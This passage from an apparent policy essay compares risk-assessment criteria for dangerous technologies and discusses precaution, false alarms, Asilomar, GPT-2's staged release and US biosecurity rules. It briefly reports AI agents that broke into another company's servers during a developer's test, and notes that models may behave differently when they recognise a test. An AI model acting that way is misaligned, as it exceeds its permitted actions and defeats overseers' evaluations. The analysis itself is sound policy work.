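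The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Appendix 1 describes "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, summarises their characteristics: the risk is specific to advanced capabilities, has a significant impact, moves quickly, compounds or cascades, is difficult or impossible to reverse, and has an asymmetric impact. Developers who sign the Code use characteristics like these to identify risks themselves, but they must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

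### Nine shared criteria

Four of the criteria that recur in these lists describe the harm itself. Severity is how large the harm would be. Irreversibility is how hard it would be to undo the harm or stop it from continuing. Spread is whether the harm reaches people who were nowhere near the point of release, as a contagious virus can and a toxin usually can't. Speed is how quickly the damage builds up compared with how quickly anyone could respond. It differs from Tucker's imminence, which is how soon misuse could begin, and from his rate of advance, which is how fast the technology improves.

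Assessors can apply the same word very differently. Chin classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as having "internalized" reach, which he defines as consequences mostly confined to those directly involved. That may be true of a poison in one building, but an epidemic can spread far beyond the people directly involved.

Three more criteria concern the people who might cause harm and those who would have to stop them. Ease of access covers the money, equipment and skill an attacker needs. Attack has the advantage over defence when causing harm takes far fewer resources than preventing it or limiting the damage. For example, an attacker may need only one flaw in a hospital's software, while the hospital has to protect every system. The Code's related idea of "asymmetric impact" refers to a few actors or events setting off very large effects. Difficulty of detection is the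 chance that nobody notices the preparations, or the harm itself, until it is too late to act. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*, written for US regulators, treats "lack of detectability" as part of a harm's likelihood, because an unnoticed fault remains uncorrected.

The last two criteria require looking beyond the technology itself. Novelty, or marginal risk, is how much the technology adds to the risk that exists without it. Tucker would not give a technology an overall risk rating of MEDIUM or HIGH unless it offered a significant advantage over established ways of causing harm. The size of the added risk depends on the baseline. OpenAI's framework suggests using the tools available in 2021, so a new model can still meet this criterion even if last year's models could do almost as much. The other criterion is whether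 any rule could work, which depends on whether a government or company could find the relevant activity and influence it.

This table shows which criteria each checklist uses. "Partly" means that a broader criterion covers some of the same ground.

| Criterion | Tucker | National Academies | European Commission | OpenAI | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
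| Irreversibility | No | Partly | No | Yes, or speed | Yes |
| Spread beyond release | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Speed of harm | No | No | No | Yes, or irreversibility | Yes |
| Ease of access | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Advantage of attack | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Difficulty of detection | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Novelty | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a rule could work | Yes, scored separately | Partly | No | Partly | No |

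The two biosecurity checklists focus mainly on who could carry out an attack, because they were written with weapons in mind and it matters whether a terrorist group or only a state could manage it. The AI checklists have more criteria for how a harm unfolds. This makes sense for systems that could do damage without a malicious user, since the attacker's skills are then irrelevant but the time available to respond still matters.

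### Whether governability belongs in a judgement of risk

Tucker and the National Academies disagree about how the difficulty of controlling a technology should affect its priority. The Academies are more concerned about an attack if its effects would be hard to mitigate, for example because doctors could not treat the victims or investigators could not trace the source. Tucker gives lower priority to technologies that are hard to govern. He and his colleagues rated DNA shuffling, a method for producing many genetic variants, HIGH for risk and LOW for governability. It therefore fell outside the group for which he thought specific strategies were both necessary and feasible, although he still wanted governments to monitor it and educate scientists about it.

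Both approaches make sense because they measure different things. Existing defences belong in an estimate of risk because a stockpile of vaccines, for example, changes how many people an outbreak would kill. The prospects for a future law do not change the danger. Earthquakes, for instance, are dangerous even though no law can prevent them. Governments need to know both how dangerous a technology is and how easily it could be controlled, but combining the two into one score may make the technologies that are most dangerous and hardest to control look only moderately important.

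Tucker compares nuclear and biological materials to show why some technologies are much harder to control than others. Highly enriched uranium does not exist in nature, is costly to make, has few civilian uses and gives off radiation that inspectors can detect at a distance. Pathogens occur naturally and have many uses in medicine, and inspectors cannot detect them at a distance. Inspectors can also track uranium by weight, but this would be pointless for pathogens because they reproduce.

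A low governability score can also reflect earlier decisions not to control a technology. Tucker's team rated gene therapy HIGH largely because regulators already supervised its clinical use. They rated synthetic biology with standard genetic parts LOW partly because researchers shared those parts openly, but Tucker added that someone could restrict access to the parts registry or vet its users. Using that low score as a reason against controls would be circular.

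### Risks that nobody can measure yet

OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable matters in practice because a company that promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold needs a way to tell when that has happened. Without a test, staff could argue indefinitely about whether the promise applies, and a company under commercial pressure would probably decide that it doesn't.

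How easily a risk can be measured has little to do with how large it is. OpenAI has measured models' hacking skills for years using exercises with a clear right answer, but it is much harder to test a system that may behave differently when it recognises a test. A company that chooses which risks to track by how easily it can measure them may collect excellent data on a lesser danger and neglect the worst one.

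OpenAI partly avoids this by sorting risks into two groups. According to the Future of Life Institute, the tracked categories in the April 2025 version were biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The research categories, which need further work, included nuclear and radiological risks and long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human direction. The Hugging Face attack fifteen months later depended heavily on agents working for days on their own, a kind of behaviour for which OpenAI had not yet set a threshold. However, cybersecurity was already tracked, and nothing shows that tracking autonomy as well would have prevented the attack.

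Anthropic's May 2025 policy left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because this capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". Google DeepMind included harmful manipulation in its framework that September, and the EU Code requires every signatory to consider it. The Code's approach is better for deciding what to watch, because someone should be studying a poorly understood risk. Anthropic's reason is stronger for automatic restrictions, since a bad test could block a harmless model and pass a dangerous one. How well a risk can be measured should therefore affect what a company does about it more than whether the company looks for it.

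### Averages and extreme values

Tucker's method averages ratings, so a low rating can cancel out a high one. He acknowledges that the result is only a "rough estimate". Part of the problem is that HIGH, MEDIUM and LOW rank things without measuring how far apart they are. A shooting that kills ten people and an epidemic that kills ten million differ by a factor of a million, but they are only two steps apart on a three-step scale. The Special Competitive Studies Project warns about this in its own framework, where assessors may score harms from 1 to 5. A 4 does not mean exactly twice as much as a 2, so a total of such scores has no precise meaning.

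Tucker's assessors did not always follow the average. If LOW counts as 1, MEDIUM as 2 and HIGH as 3, four of the technologies have the same risk average, 1.75. The assessors rated three of them MEDIUM, including RNA interference, a technique for silencing genes. They rated the fourth LOW. This was transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic pulses to affect the brain, and they explained that it works on one person at a time and so can't cause mass casualties. Letting one extreme value decide the rating was sensible, and it fits a second rule that Tucker gives in words. Under that rule, a technology rates HIGH if misuse is imminent and could do large-scale harm, MEDIUM if only one of these is true, and LOW if neither is.

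Other departures are harder to explain. Magnetic stimulation and aerosol vaccines have the same governability average, 2.4, but the team rated one HIGH and the other MEDIUM. Viral genome synthesis averages exactly 2.0, which should make it MEDIUM, but the 2010 report rates it HIGH and lists it as one of the two most urgent technologies. By the 2012 book, only miniature chemical reactors were HIGH on both scores, according to a review by Michael Moodie, a former US arms-control official, in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*. Moodie praises the rigour of the case studies but asks whether another equally expert group would have reached the same ratings. The answer matters for how governments spend money and whom they regulate, because a single changed rating moved viral genome synthesis out of the top group.

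The usual alternative to averaging is multiplication. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, describes the conventional view that a technology's dual-use potential is the size of its possible harms and benefits multiplied by their likelihood. Multiplication avoids hiding a huge harm in an average, but it requires real quantities, which are often missing for new technologies.

OpenAI and Meta require a risk to pass every one of their tests, so a high score for novelty can't make up for a harm that isn't severe. But one mistaken "no" removes a risk from the list altogether. A slow harm that people could reverse only at ruinous cost might fail OpenAI's last test, depending on what counts as a feasible remedy.

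A better rule for catastrophic risks would send any technology that could cause extreme harm to a detailed review, whatever its average. Assessors would still need evidence of a pathway to that harm. Otherwise, anyone could get any technology listed by inventing a terrible enough scenario. Assessors could then use the likelihood of the harm and the available remedies to decide what to do next.

### Three technologies on Tucker's scale

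Scoring pathogen enhancement, frontier AI and 3D-printed firearms by Tucker's method shows how much the ratings depend on judgement. Pathogen enhancement here means gain-of-function research that makes a microbe more dangerous. Frontier AI has too many applications, with different levels of risk, to score as a whole, which is also why Tucker left out nanobiotechnology. The ratings for AI below therefore cover only its use in cyberattacks, the best-documented danger. All the ratings are illustrative, and each is marked as based mainly on evidence or on judgement.

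| Part of the risk score | Pathogen enhancement | Frontier AI in cyberattacks | 3D-printed firearms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of misuse | LOW (some evidence) | HIGH (judgement) | MEDIUM (judgement) |
| Accessibility | MEDIUM (judgement) | HIGH (evidence) | HIGH (evidence) |
| Magnitude of potential harm | HIGH (judgement) | MEDIUM (judgement) | LOW (evidence) |
| Imminence | MEDIUM (judgement) | HIGH (evidence) | HIGH (evidence) |
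| Average | 2.0 | 2.75 | 2.25 |

The evidence that misusing biology is hard comes partly from failed attempts. Tucker describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had a lot of money and recruited university scientists in the early 1990s. It obtained a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax by mistake and failed to grow the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin, and its biological attacks injured nobody. This is useful evidence, but it concerns one group, three decades ago, that was not trying to enhance a pathogen. Accessibility is also uncertain, because an outsider would need a specialised laboratory, while Tucker notes that a scientist who already works in one could misuse it at little expense.

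The HIGH rating for magnitude is based on extrapolation. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, so a contagious pathogen can cause a global catastrophe. Scientists can only estimate whether a particular enhanced pathogen would spread as the 1918 virus did, and experts disagreed sharply about the influenza experiments of the 2010s. The imminence rating is also mostly a judgement, because the research techniques exist but nobody has publicly documented an attack with an enhanced pathogen.

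For frontier AI, the evidence is strongest on access and imminence. Anyone can use a chatbot or download an open-weight model, and criminals already use AI in their operations. Ease of misuse is more debatable, because people can give instructions in ordinary language but public products have safeguards. Magnitude is the hardest to rate. A table in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Concluding Observations*, partly adapted from Tucker's work, lists massive loss of life as a possible effect of biological technology, but mainly economic damage, with indirect loss of life, for information technology. That supports a rating of MEDIUM. Someone who expects AI agents to disable hospitals or power grids across a country would choose HIGH, which would raise the average from 2.75 to 3.

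The ratings for printed firearms are the most certain. In 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published files for a printable pistol, and people copied them before the US government had them taken down. Printed firearms exist and can kill, but each one harms only people within range, and the weapons do not reproduce.

The averages rank printed firearms above pathogen enhancement, an order few biosecurity experts would accept. Printed guns score high on everything except the most important criterion, how much harm they could do. Tucker's novelty test corrects the ranking by capping their overall rating at LOW, because they are no more destructive than ordinary guns. Applying the test still takes some judgement, because where gun laws are strict, printing may give people a weapon they couldn't otherwise get, though not a deadlier one.

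The rating for pathogen enhancement is also very sensitive to small changes. An assessor could reasonably raise ease of misuse to MEDIUM and imminence to HIGH, which would bring the average to 2.5, a score Tucker's team treated as HIGH for psychoactive drugs. The HIGH rating for AI cyberattacks is more stable, because lowering magnitude to LOW would still leave an average of 2.5. It is stable because misuse is easy and already happening, and it does not show that AI could do more damage than a pathogen.

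The three technologies differ much less in governability. Pathogen enhancement depends on both know-how and specialised laboratories, and the field moves quickly and has spread to many countries. Frontier AI also moves quickly, and model weights are easy to copy, though few companies can afford to train a leading model. Printing a gun takes only a common machine and a digital file. Reasonable ratings put all three near MEDIUM, for which Tucker's procedure suggests voluntary guidelines and codes of conduct. Yet his report also describes binding US rules on who may have access to dangerous pathogens, so the average rating is a poor guide to whether a particular law could work. A government can regulate the parts of a technology within its reach, such as laboratories or data centres, even if it cannot control the rest.

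Tucker's scheme also assumes that someone wants to do harm, because he considered any rating of intent too speculative. In a review, Moodie objects that this oversimplifies the problem and cites a case study from Tucker's own book. In the early 1950s, British defence officials asked chemical companies for information about compounds too poisonous to sell. Many companies resisted, but the officials obtained one failed pesticide and turned it into a new kind of nerve agent. The toxic compound became a weapon only when people with a purpose and an organisation took it up. Evans likewise objects that multiplying harm by likelihood neglects the social setting in which people use science. Tucker's "risk of misuse" is therefore closer to a measure of hazard and access than to a full estimate of risk.

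Presuming intent has a more serious drawback for pathogen enhancement and AI, where some of the worst possibilities involve no malicious person. A researcher could accidentally catch an enhanced virus in a laboratory and carry it home. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test set by their developer. Neither event counts as misuse on Tucker's scale, however easy, imminent or harmful it might be, so an assessor who used only that scale would leave both out.

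## Precaution, cost-benefit analysis and the record of early warnings

A high score on a checklist like Tucker's is a reason to study a technology. A government that wants to restrict it before it has harmed anyone needs a longer argument, with four premises:

1. The technology could cause a catastrophe.
2. If regulators wait for proof, they may act too late.
3. Early rules would make the catastrophe less likely or less severe.
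4. The cost of those rules is acceptable.

Critics of early rules usually dispute one of these premises. Some recall past scares that came to nothing and doubt that a catastrophe is a real possibility. Some trust society to repair damage as it appears, so they deny that waiting is so dangerous. Others doubt that the rules would reduce the harm, because they expect banned work to move abroad or a rival to copy a withheld product. Collingridge's dilemma is another reason for this doubt, since a regulator who acts early may restrict the wrong thing. Still others think society would lose too much in medicines and economic growth.

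### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that a government may act against a danger before science has confirmed it. It first appeared in German law in the 1970s, and later in environmental treaties and the EU's Maastricht Treaty. It has no universally accepted definition, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) points out, and its versions differ mainly in how much scientific uncertainty is enough to prompt action.

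The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Regulators still have to weigh everything else. The principle is easy to accept because they hardly ever have full certainty, but it doesn't tell them how much evidence is enough or which measures to choose.

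A strong version of the precautionary principle requires whoever creates a possible risk to show that the activity is safe, and requires the government to regulate even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that this version gives no direction. Every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a regulator who applied the principle consistently could neither permit a technology nor restrict it. For example, scientists might want to make an influenza virus more transmissible to learn which natural strains to watch. Allowing the experiment risks a laboratory escape, but forbidding it risks leaving the world less prepared for a natural pandemic, and nobody can prove that either choice is safe.

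Defenders of the precautionary principle can reply that only people who introduce something new should have to prove its safety. That makes the principle usable, but it accepts existing dangers without giving a reason. For example, Sunstein (2024) notes in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that aggressive regulation of genetically modified crops could deprive people in extreme poverty of a cheap source of nutrition.

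Sunstein objects to taking precautions against every risk at once, but he accepts some precaution. In *Paralyzing Principle* he compares it to insurance, and agrees that spending money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster makes sense. He adds a political reason for precaution in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), because politicians may delay without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits are in the distant future.

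### Maximin and unknown probabilities

Regulators of a new technology can often list the possible outcomes without being able to assign probabilities to them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

Maximin, a decision rule for such cases, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, someone who chooses A will either receive $100 or be shot, and someone who chooses B will receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B. Gardiner, adapting John Rawls's theory of justice, recommends the rule when there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains that caution gives up, and the less cautious option could end in disaster. He also requires the threat to be realistic.

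Sunstein is less enthusiastic. In *Maximin* (2020) he calls the rule, in general, "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", because it is likely to reduce well-being. A society that spent everything it had on preventing one catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for an extremely bad hazard with a 90% chance of occurring. He defends maximin only when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and caution does not bring extremely large losses. Regulators can often judge whether these conditions hold without knowing any probabilities. Suppose allowing a technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, a loss of $10 million. Maximin favours a ban, but a government that can easily absorb the loss has good reason to allow the technology.

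Economists have objected that only someone infinitely risk-averse would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks this objection is wrong because it assumes probabilities that regulators don't have. He gives more weight to the objection that complete ignorance is rare. Regulators may not know whether the probability is 1% or 5%, for example, but still know that it lies in that range.

His conditions do not favour maximin for AI as a whole, because eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing what he calls extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. They fit a ban on creating mirror organisms much better, because the ban would sacrifice little useful research.

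### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose a government is considering a licensing rule for some technology. The figures here are invented. Over ten years, the rule would cost $2 billion in paperwork, delays and lost products, and it would eliminate the risk of a disaster costing $1 trillion. One group of experts puts the chance of that disaster without the rule at 1 in 10,000 over the ten years, and another puts it at 1 in 100.

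| | Without the rule | With the rule | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if the chance is 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $2 billion | No rule |
| Expected loss if the chance is 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $2 billion | Rule |
| Worst possible loss (maximin) | $1 trillion | $2 billion | Rule |

The verdict changes at the probability, p, where the expected loss from the disaster equals the cost of the rule:

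p × $1 trillion = $2 billion, so p = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

If the chance of disaster is higher than 1 in 500, the rule is worth its cost. Maximin favours the rule whichever group is right, and would still favour it if the chance were one in a billion.

The break-even point is useful because the government only has to know which side of it the true probability lies on. Sunstein recommends this kind of analysis where regulators can at least set bounds. For example, a rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of $150 million to $5 billion should go ahead, since even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost.

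In the invented case, the experts' estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point of 1 in 500. If the government thinks the more worried group has at least about a 19% chance of being right, the weighted average exceeds that point and the rule has a positive expected net benefit. But the government needs a reason for choosing that weight. Sunstein considers it arbitrary to give every possibility equal weight, because a lack of information about probabilities is not evidence that they are equal.

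The result also depends on how well the rule works. If it only halves the chance of disaster, the break-even point rises to 1 in 250. The rule also no longer passes the maximin test, because the disaster could still happen with the rule in place, and society would lose $1 trillion plus the $2 billion it had spent on the rule. Taken literally, maximin therefore supports only precautions that rule out the worst case, which few real precautions do.

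The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a more workable version in 1989. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected value using the most pessimistic credible probability, then picks the option that does best. If that probability is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $7 billion with the half-effective rule and $10 billion without it, so the government adopts the rule. The argument is then about which probabilities are credible, and past warnings are one source of evidence.

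### Hansen and Tickner's search for false alarms

A false alarm is a warning that led to restrictions on something later shown not to be harmful. Critics of precaution often say that such cases are common. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms.

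They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected risk and later science showed with at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. To judge the science, they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and then at journal articles. Only four cases met these criteria.

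| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

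Two of the four cases involved restrictions on a product. From 1977, the US government required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it does not cause the disease in humans. The US Food and Drug Administration was also slow to approve irradiated food, despite evidence that it was safe to eat. In the other two cases, officials overprepared for a natural threat. The US Department of Agriculture decided to plant more maize in 1971 because it expected another severe outbreak of a crop disease, and in 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.

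The swine flu programme did the most damage. A new strain resembling the deadly 1918 virus had appeared among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. President Ford obtained $135 million for vaccines, and about 40 million people were vaccinated. Officials then suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the epidemic never came. One government adviser had suggested producing the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, which would have been slower but much easier to correct. Others thought distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly debated the idea.

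Hansen and Tickner admit that their classification is partly subjective, and the unsettled cases make the number of false alarms very uncertain. Of the 32 cases they classed as either real risks or false alarms, four (one in eight) were false alarms. If scientists eventually found all the unsettled risks to be harmless, and governments had regulated every one of them, the number of false alarms would rise to 36, or 41% of the list.

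The way Hansen and Tickner chose their cases is a bigger limitation. They started with accusations of overregulation, mostly from four publications, so their result shows that those accusations were often wrong, but not how often early warnings are right. Measuring that would require following up a representative set of warnings, including forgotten ones. Their claim that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers therefore goes further than their count supports.

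Even a reliable count would not show whether governments are too cautious. In the invented example, the rule is worth adopting if the chance of disaster is just over 1 in 500. A government that adopted 500 such rules for 500 technologies would prevent about one disaster, and the other 499 rules would look unnecessary afterwards. Hansen and Tickner similarly do not think that mass vaccination against swine flu was obviously an overreaction, given what scientists knew in 1976 and how many people might have died.

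### Recombinant DNA, from the 1974 pause to looser rules

Recombinant DNA, a well-known candidate for a false alarm, is missing from the list of 88. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to use this technique to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some of the first warnings came from scientists in the field. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg lectured on combining DNA from a monkey tumour virus with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. About eighty people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering.

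In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some recombinant DNA research. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports their conclusion that most of the work should resume, with safeguards that matched the estimated risk. They defined four levels of containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed facilities with airlocks, and wanted riskier experiments to use microbes that could barely survive outside a laboratory. They deferred a few kinds of experiment, including some with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, because no available safeguards were good enough.

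They admitted that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted to start with strict standards and reassess them at annual meetings. They also wanted research into questions they could not answer, such as whether altered bacteria could survive in nature. They recognised that many of the hazards might prove less serious than they suspected.

In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the recombinant DNA research it funded. Later studies suggested that the usual laboratory bacteria were unlikely to cause an epidemic, and that tumour-virus DNA was far less infectious to mice when bacteria carried it than in its natural form. The NIH began to loosen the guidelines substantially in the late 1970s and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Paul Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that researchers had since done countless experiments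 without a reported incident.

The general fear was therefore largely mistaken, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 call for a pause, later attacked the controls as unnecessary. But the pause lasted only about seven months, and scientists had imposed it on themselves. The lack of accidents could mean that the work was harmless or that the safeguards worked. The laboratory studies are better evidence because they tested specific ways the feared harm could have occurred.

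Asilomar is a poor model for preventing biological weapons. The organisers left deliberate misuse off the agenda, and a voluntary safety code cannot stop a government that wants a weapon. In the same decade, the Soviet Union began a secret weapons programme that used the new genetic techniques.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

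Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of keeping the model from researchers who could have checked the company's claims. OpenAI presented the staged release as an experiment in responsible publication. During the nine months of the release, it worked with outside groups that studied how convincing the model's text was and how well software could detect it.

People still disagree about whether OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm. It would not count as one under Hansen and Tickner's definition, because no government regulated the model. Nobody has linked GPT-2 to a serious harm, but this is only weakly reassuring, because people can rarely prove which model wrote a text. People later used more capable models for spam and propaganda, so OpenAI was right about how the harm could occur, but it probably overestimated GPT-2.

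It is also doubtful that holding the model back reduced any harm. In August 2019, two graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model. They estimated that training it had taken about $50,000 worth of computing. One company's restraint had delayed public access to such a model by about six months. That restraint also had few drawbacks, and OpenAI could end it at any time.

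The larger harm may be to the credibility of later warnings. People who remember GPT-2 have some reason to discount what AI companies say about their own products, but they still need to examine the evidence on each new model. GPT-2 could produce misleading text, while the agents that OpenAI tested in July 2026 broke into another company's servers.

### Resilience as a rival strategy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that waiting is as dangerous as supporters of early rules believe. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. Developers may improve such technologies quickly, they argue, but businesses, hospitals and governments take decades to reorganise their work around them, which gives society time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give priority to resilience, society's ability to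 withstand and repair harm, and oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted organisations.

Narayanan and Kapoor would place many defences outside the AI model. A model that writes a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the user plans to advertise a product or commit fraud, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also argue that confining AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because a single leak or failure could defeat the whole strategy. Many resilience measures would be useful even if the feared catastrophe were impossible, so a false alarm would waste less money.

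Resilience works less well against harms that spread faster than defences can adapt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people have caught a new virus and the total doubles every week. If nothing slows the spread, about 100 million people will have caught it after 20 weeks. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation. Mirror organisms could be even harder to stop than a virus.

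Cyberattacks are a less clear-cut case. Defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws, and they can restore lost data from backups. But a hospital with old software may take months to install a fix, and attackers can use the flaw in the meantime. Hospitals and businesses have been slow to adopt AI, but criminals may be faster because they do not have to satisfy safety inspectors or retrain thousands of staff. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is stronger for accidents, since an AI system can do less damage where organisations have been slow to give it control.

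Resilience also requires early action, because someone has to pay for vaccine stockpiles and tested backups before a disaster. A government can take these steps without restricting developers.

### Adaptive regulation

Regulators who act early should expect to get some things wrong. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, has argued for adaptive regulation, in which a government plans from the start to gather evidence and revise its rules on a schedule. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) cites his earlier work and recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies.

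Regular reviews help because regulators often know little at first and the technology keeps changing. The paper recommends specifying extreme harms or benefits in advance and using scenarios to plan for them. It also warns that people may evade a rule or turn against it. Regulators should therefore prepare to cope with some of the harm as well as try to prevent it, which brings part of the resilience strategy into regulation.

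US air-quality law shows how this can work. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality standards every five years, and the agency has tightened several of them as evidence has accumulated. But it has often missed its deadlines, and campaigners have sued to make it finish a review. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) suggests a general reason for such delays. Rules tend to persist even when new evidence supports a change, because agreement on a rule is hard to reach and institutions favour stability.

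Air pollution harms people every year, so regulators have new data at each review. For rare catastrophes, they have to rely on near misses, laboratory studies and tests of what a technology can do. The NIH had good grounds for relaxing its recombinant DNA rules because researchers had investigated specific dangers. A government that wants to revise a rule in five years therefore has to start funding such research when it adopts the rule.

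Lawmakers also have to decide what happens to a precautionary rule if its review is late. Under a sunset clause, the rule expires on a fixed date unless they renew it, so delay removes the protection. This makes more sense for a costly rule against damage that society could repair. If the harm would be irreversible, a review clause makes more sense because the rule stays in force until someone changes it, though delay may then leave a useless burden in place.

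## How biological rules define dangerous research

A government that wants to restrict dangerous biological research has to define it. One way is to list organisms and toxins. A rule on Ebola virus, for example, would cover every laboratory that holds the virus, including one that only studies how to detect it. The government can also list types of experiment, such as making a microbe resistant to a drug. Or it can list harmful outcomes, such as a microbe that spreads more easily, regardless of which microbe or method scientists use.

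Each of these boundaries misses some dangerous work and covers some harmless work. US rules have used all three, usually together, and since 2012 they have come to rely less on names and more on outcomes.

### The select agent list

The main list-based rule in US biology covers roughly 60 "select agents and toxins", including anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and the poison ricin. Congress ordered the first version of the list in 1996, after a man with links to white supremacists bought plague bacteria by mail. The original rules covered only transfers of the agents. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The next year Congress extended the controls to anyone who possesses or uses a listed agent.

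That law, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, requires the health secretary to consider four things when deciding whether to list an agent that threatens people:

- how exposure to the agent affects human health;
- how contagious it is, and how it reaches people;
- whether drugs and vaccines against it exist, and how well they work;
- any other criteria the secretary thinks appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people.

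The agriculture secretary keeps a parallel list for threats to animals and plants, and also considers the effect on the sale of farm products. Both secretaries must review their lists at least every two years. The law names criteria covering how bad an outbreak would be and how well doctors could treat it, but it does not weight them or set a minimum score. Unlike Tucker's checklist, the named criteria leave out how easily someone could obtain or misuse the agent, although the secretary may consider this too.

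A laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent must register with the government and secure its stocks, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. These duties apply regardless of who funds the work. They are also easy to understand, because a scientist can find out whether the freezer contains a listed virus without having to predict anything.

However, the government is slow to update the list. The virus that causes SARS spread around the world in 2003, but it was not added until 2012. The list can also hinder useful research. Researchers complained for years that the controls held up vaccines for brucellosis, a livestock disease that people can catch, and officials removed the bacteria responsible only in their most recent completed review. The deeper problem is that a microbe's name is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Some laboratory strains of listed microbes are too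 weak to cause disease, so officials exempt them one at a time. A scientist could also make an unlisted microbe more dangerous than many of those on the list.

### The Fink report's experiments of concern

In 2001, scientists in Australia who were trying to make mice infertile reported that they had unintentionally created a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people and was not a select agent, but the result raised the question of whether someone could do the same to a human virus. A year later, another team made poliovirus from chemicals. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes that work as demonstrating that making genes to order is dual-use.

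The US National Academies had asked a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist, to consider how to stop biologists' work from helping terrorists. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, wanted experts to review seven types of experiment before they began. These were experiments that would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a microbe resistant to useful drugs;
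3. make a disease-causing microbe more harmful, or a harmless one dangerous;
4. make a microbe spread more easily;
5. change which species it can infect;
6. help it escape diagnosis or detection;
7. help someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

This approach can cover a microbe that nobody has thought to list. It also does not affect most research, since most biologists never plan such experiments. But the committee described the experiments partly by their results, so a scientist still has to predict what an experiment will do. The Australians had not set out to defeat a vaccine and might have answered "no" to every question.

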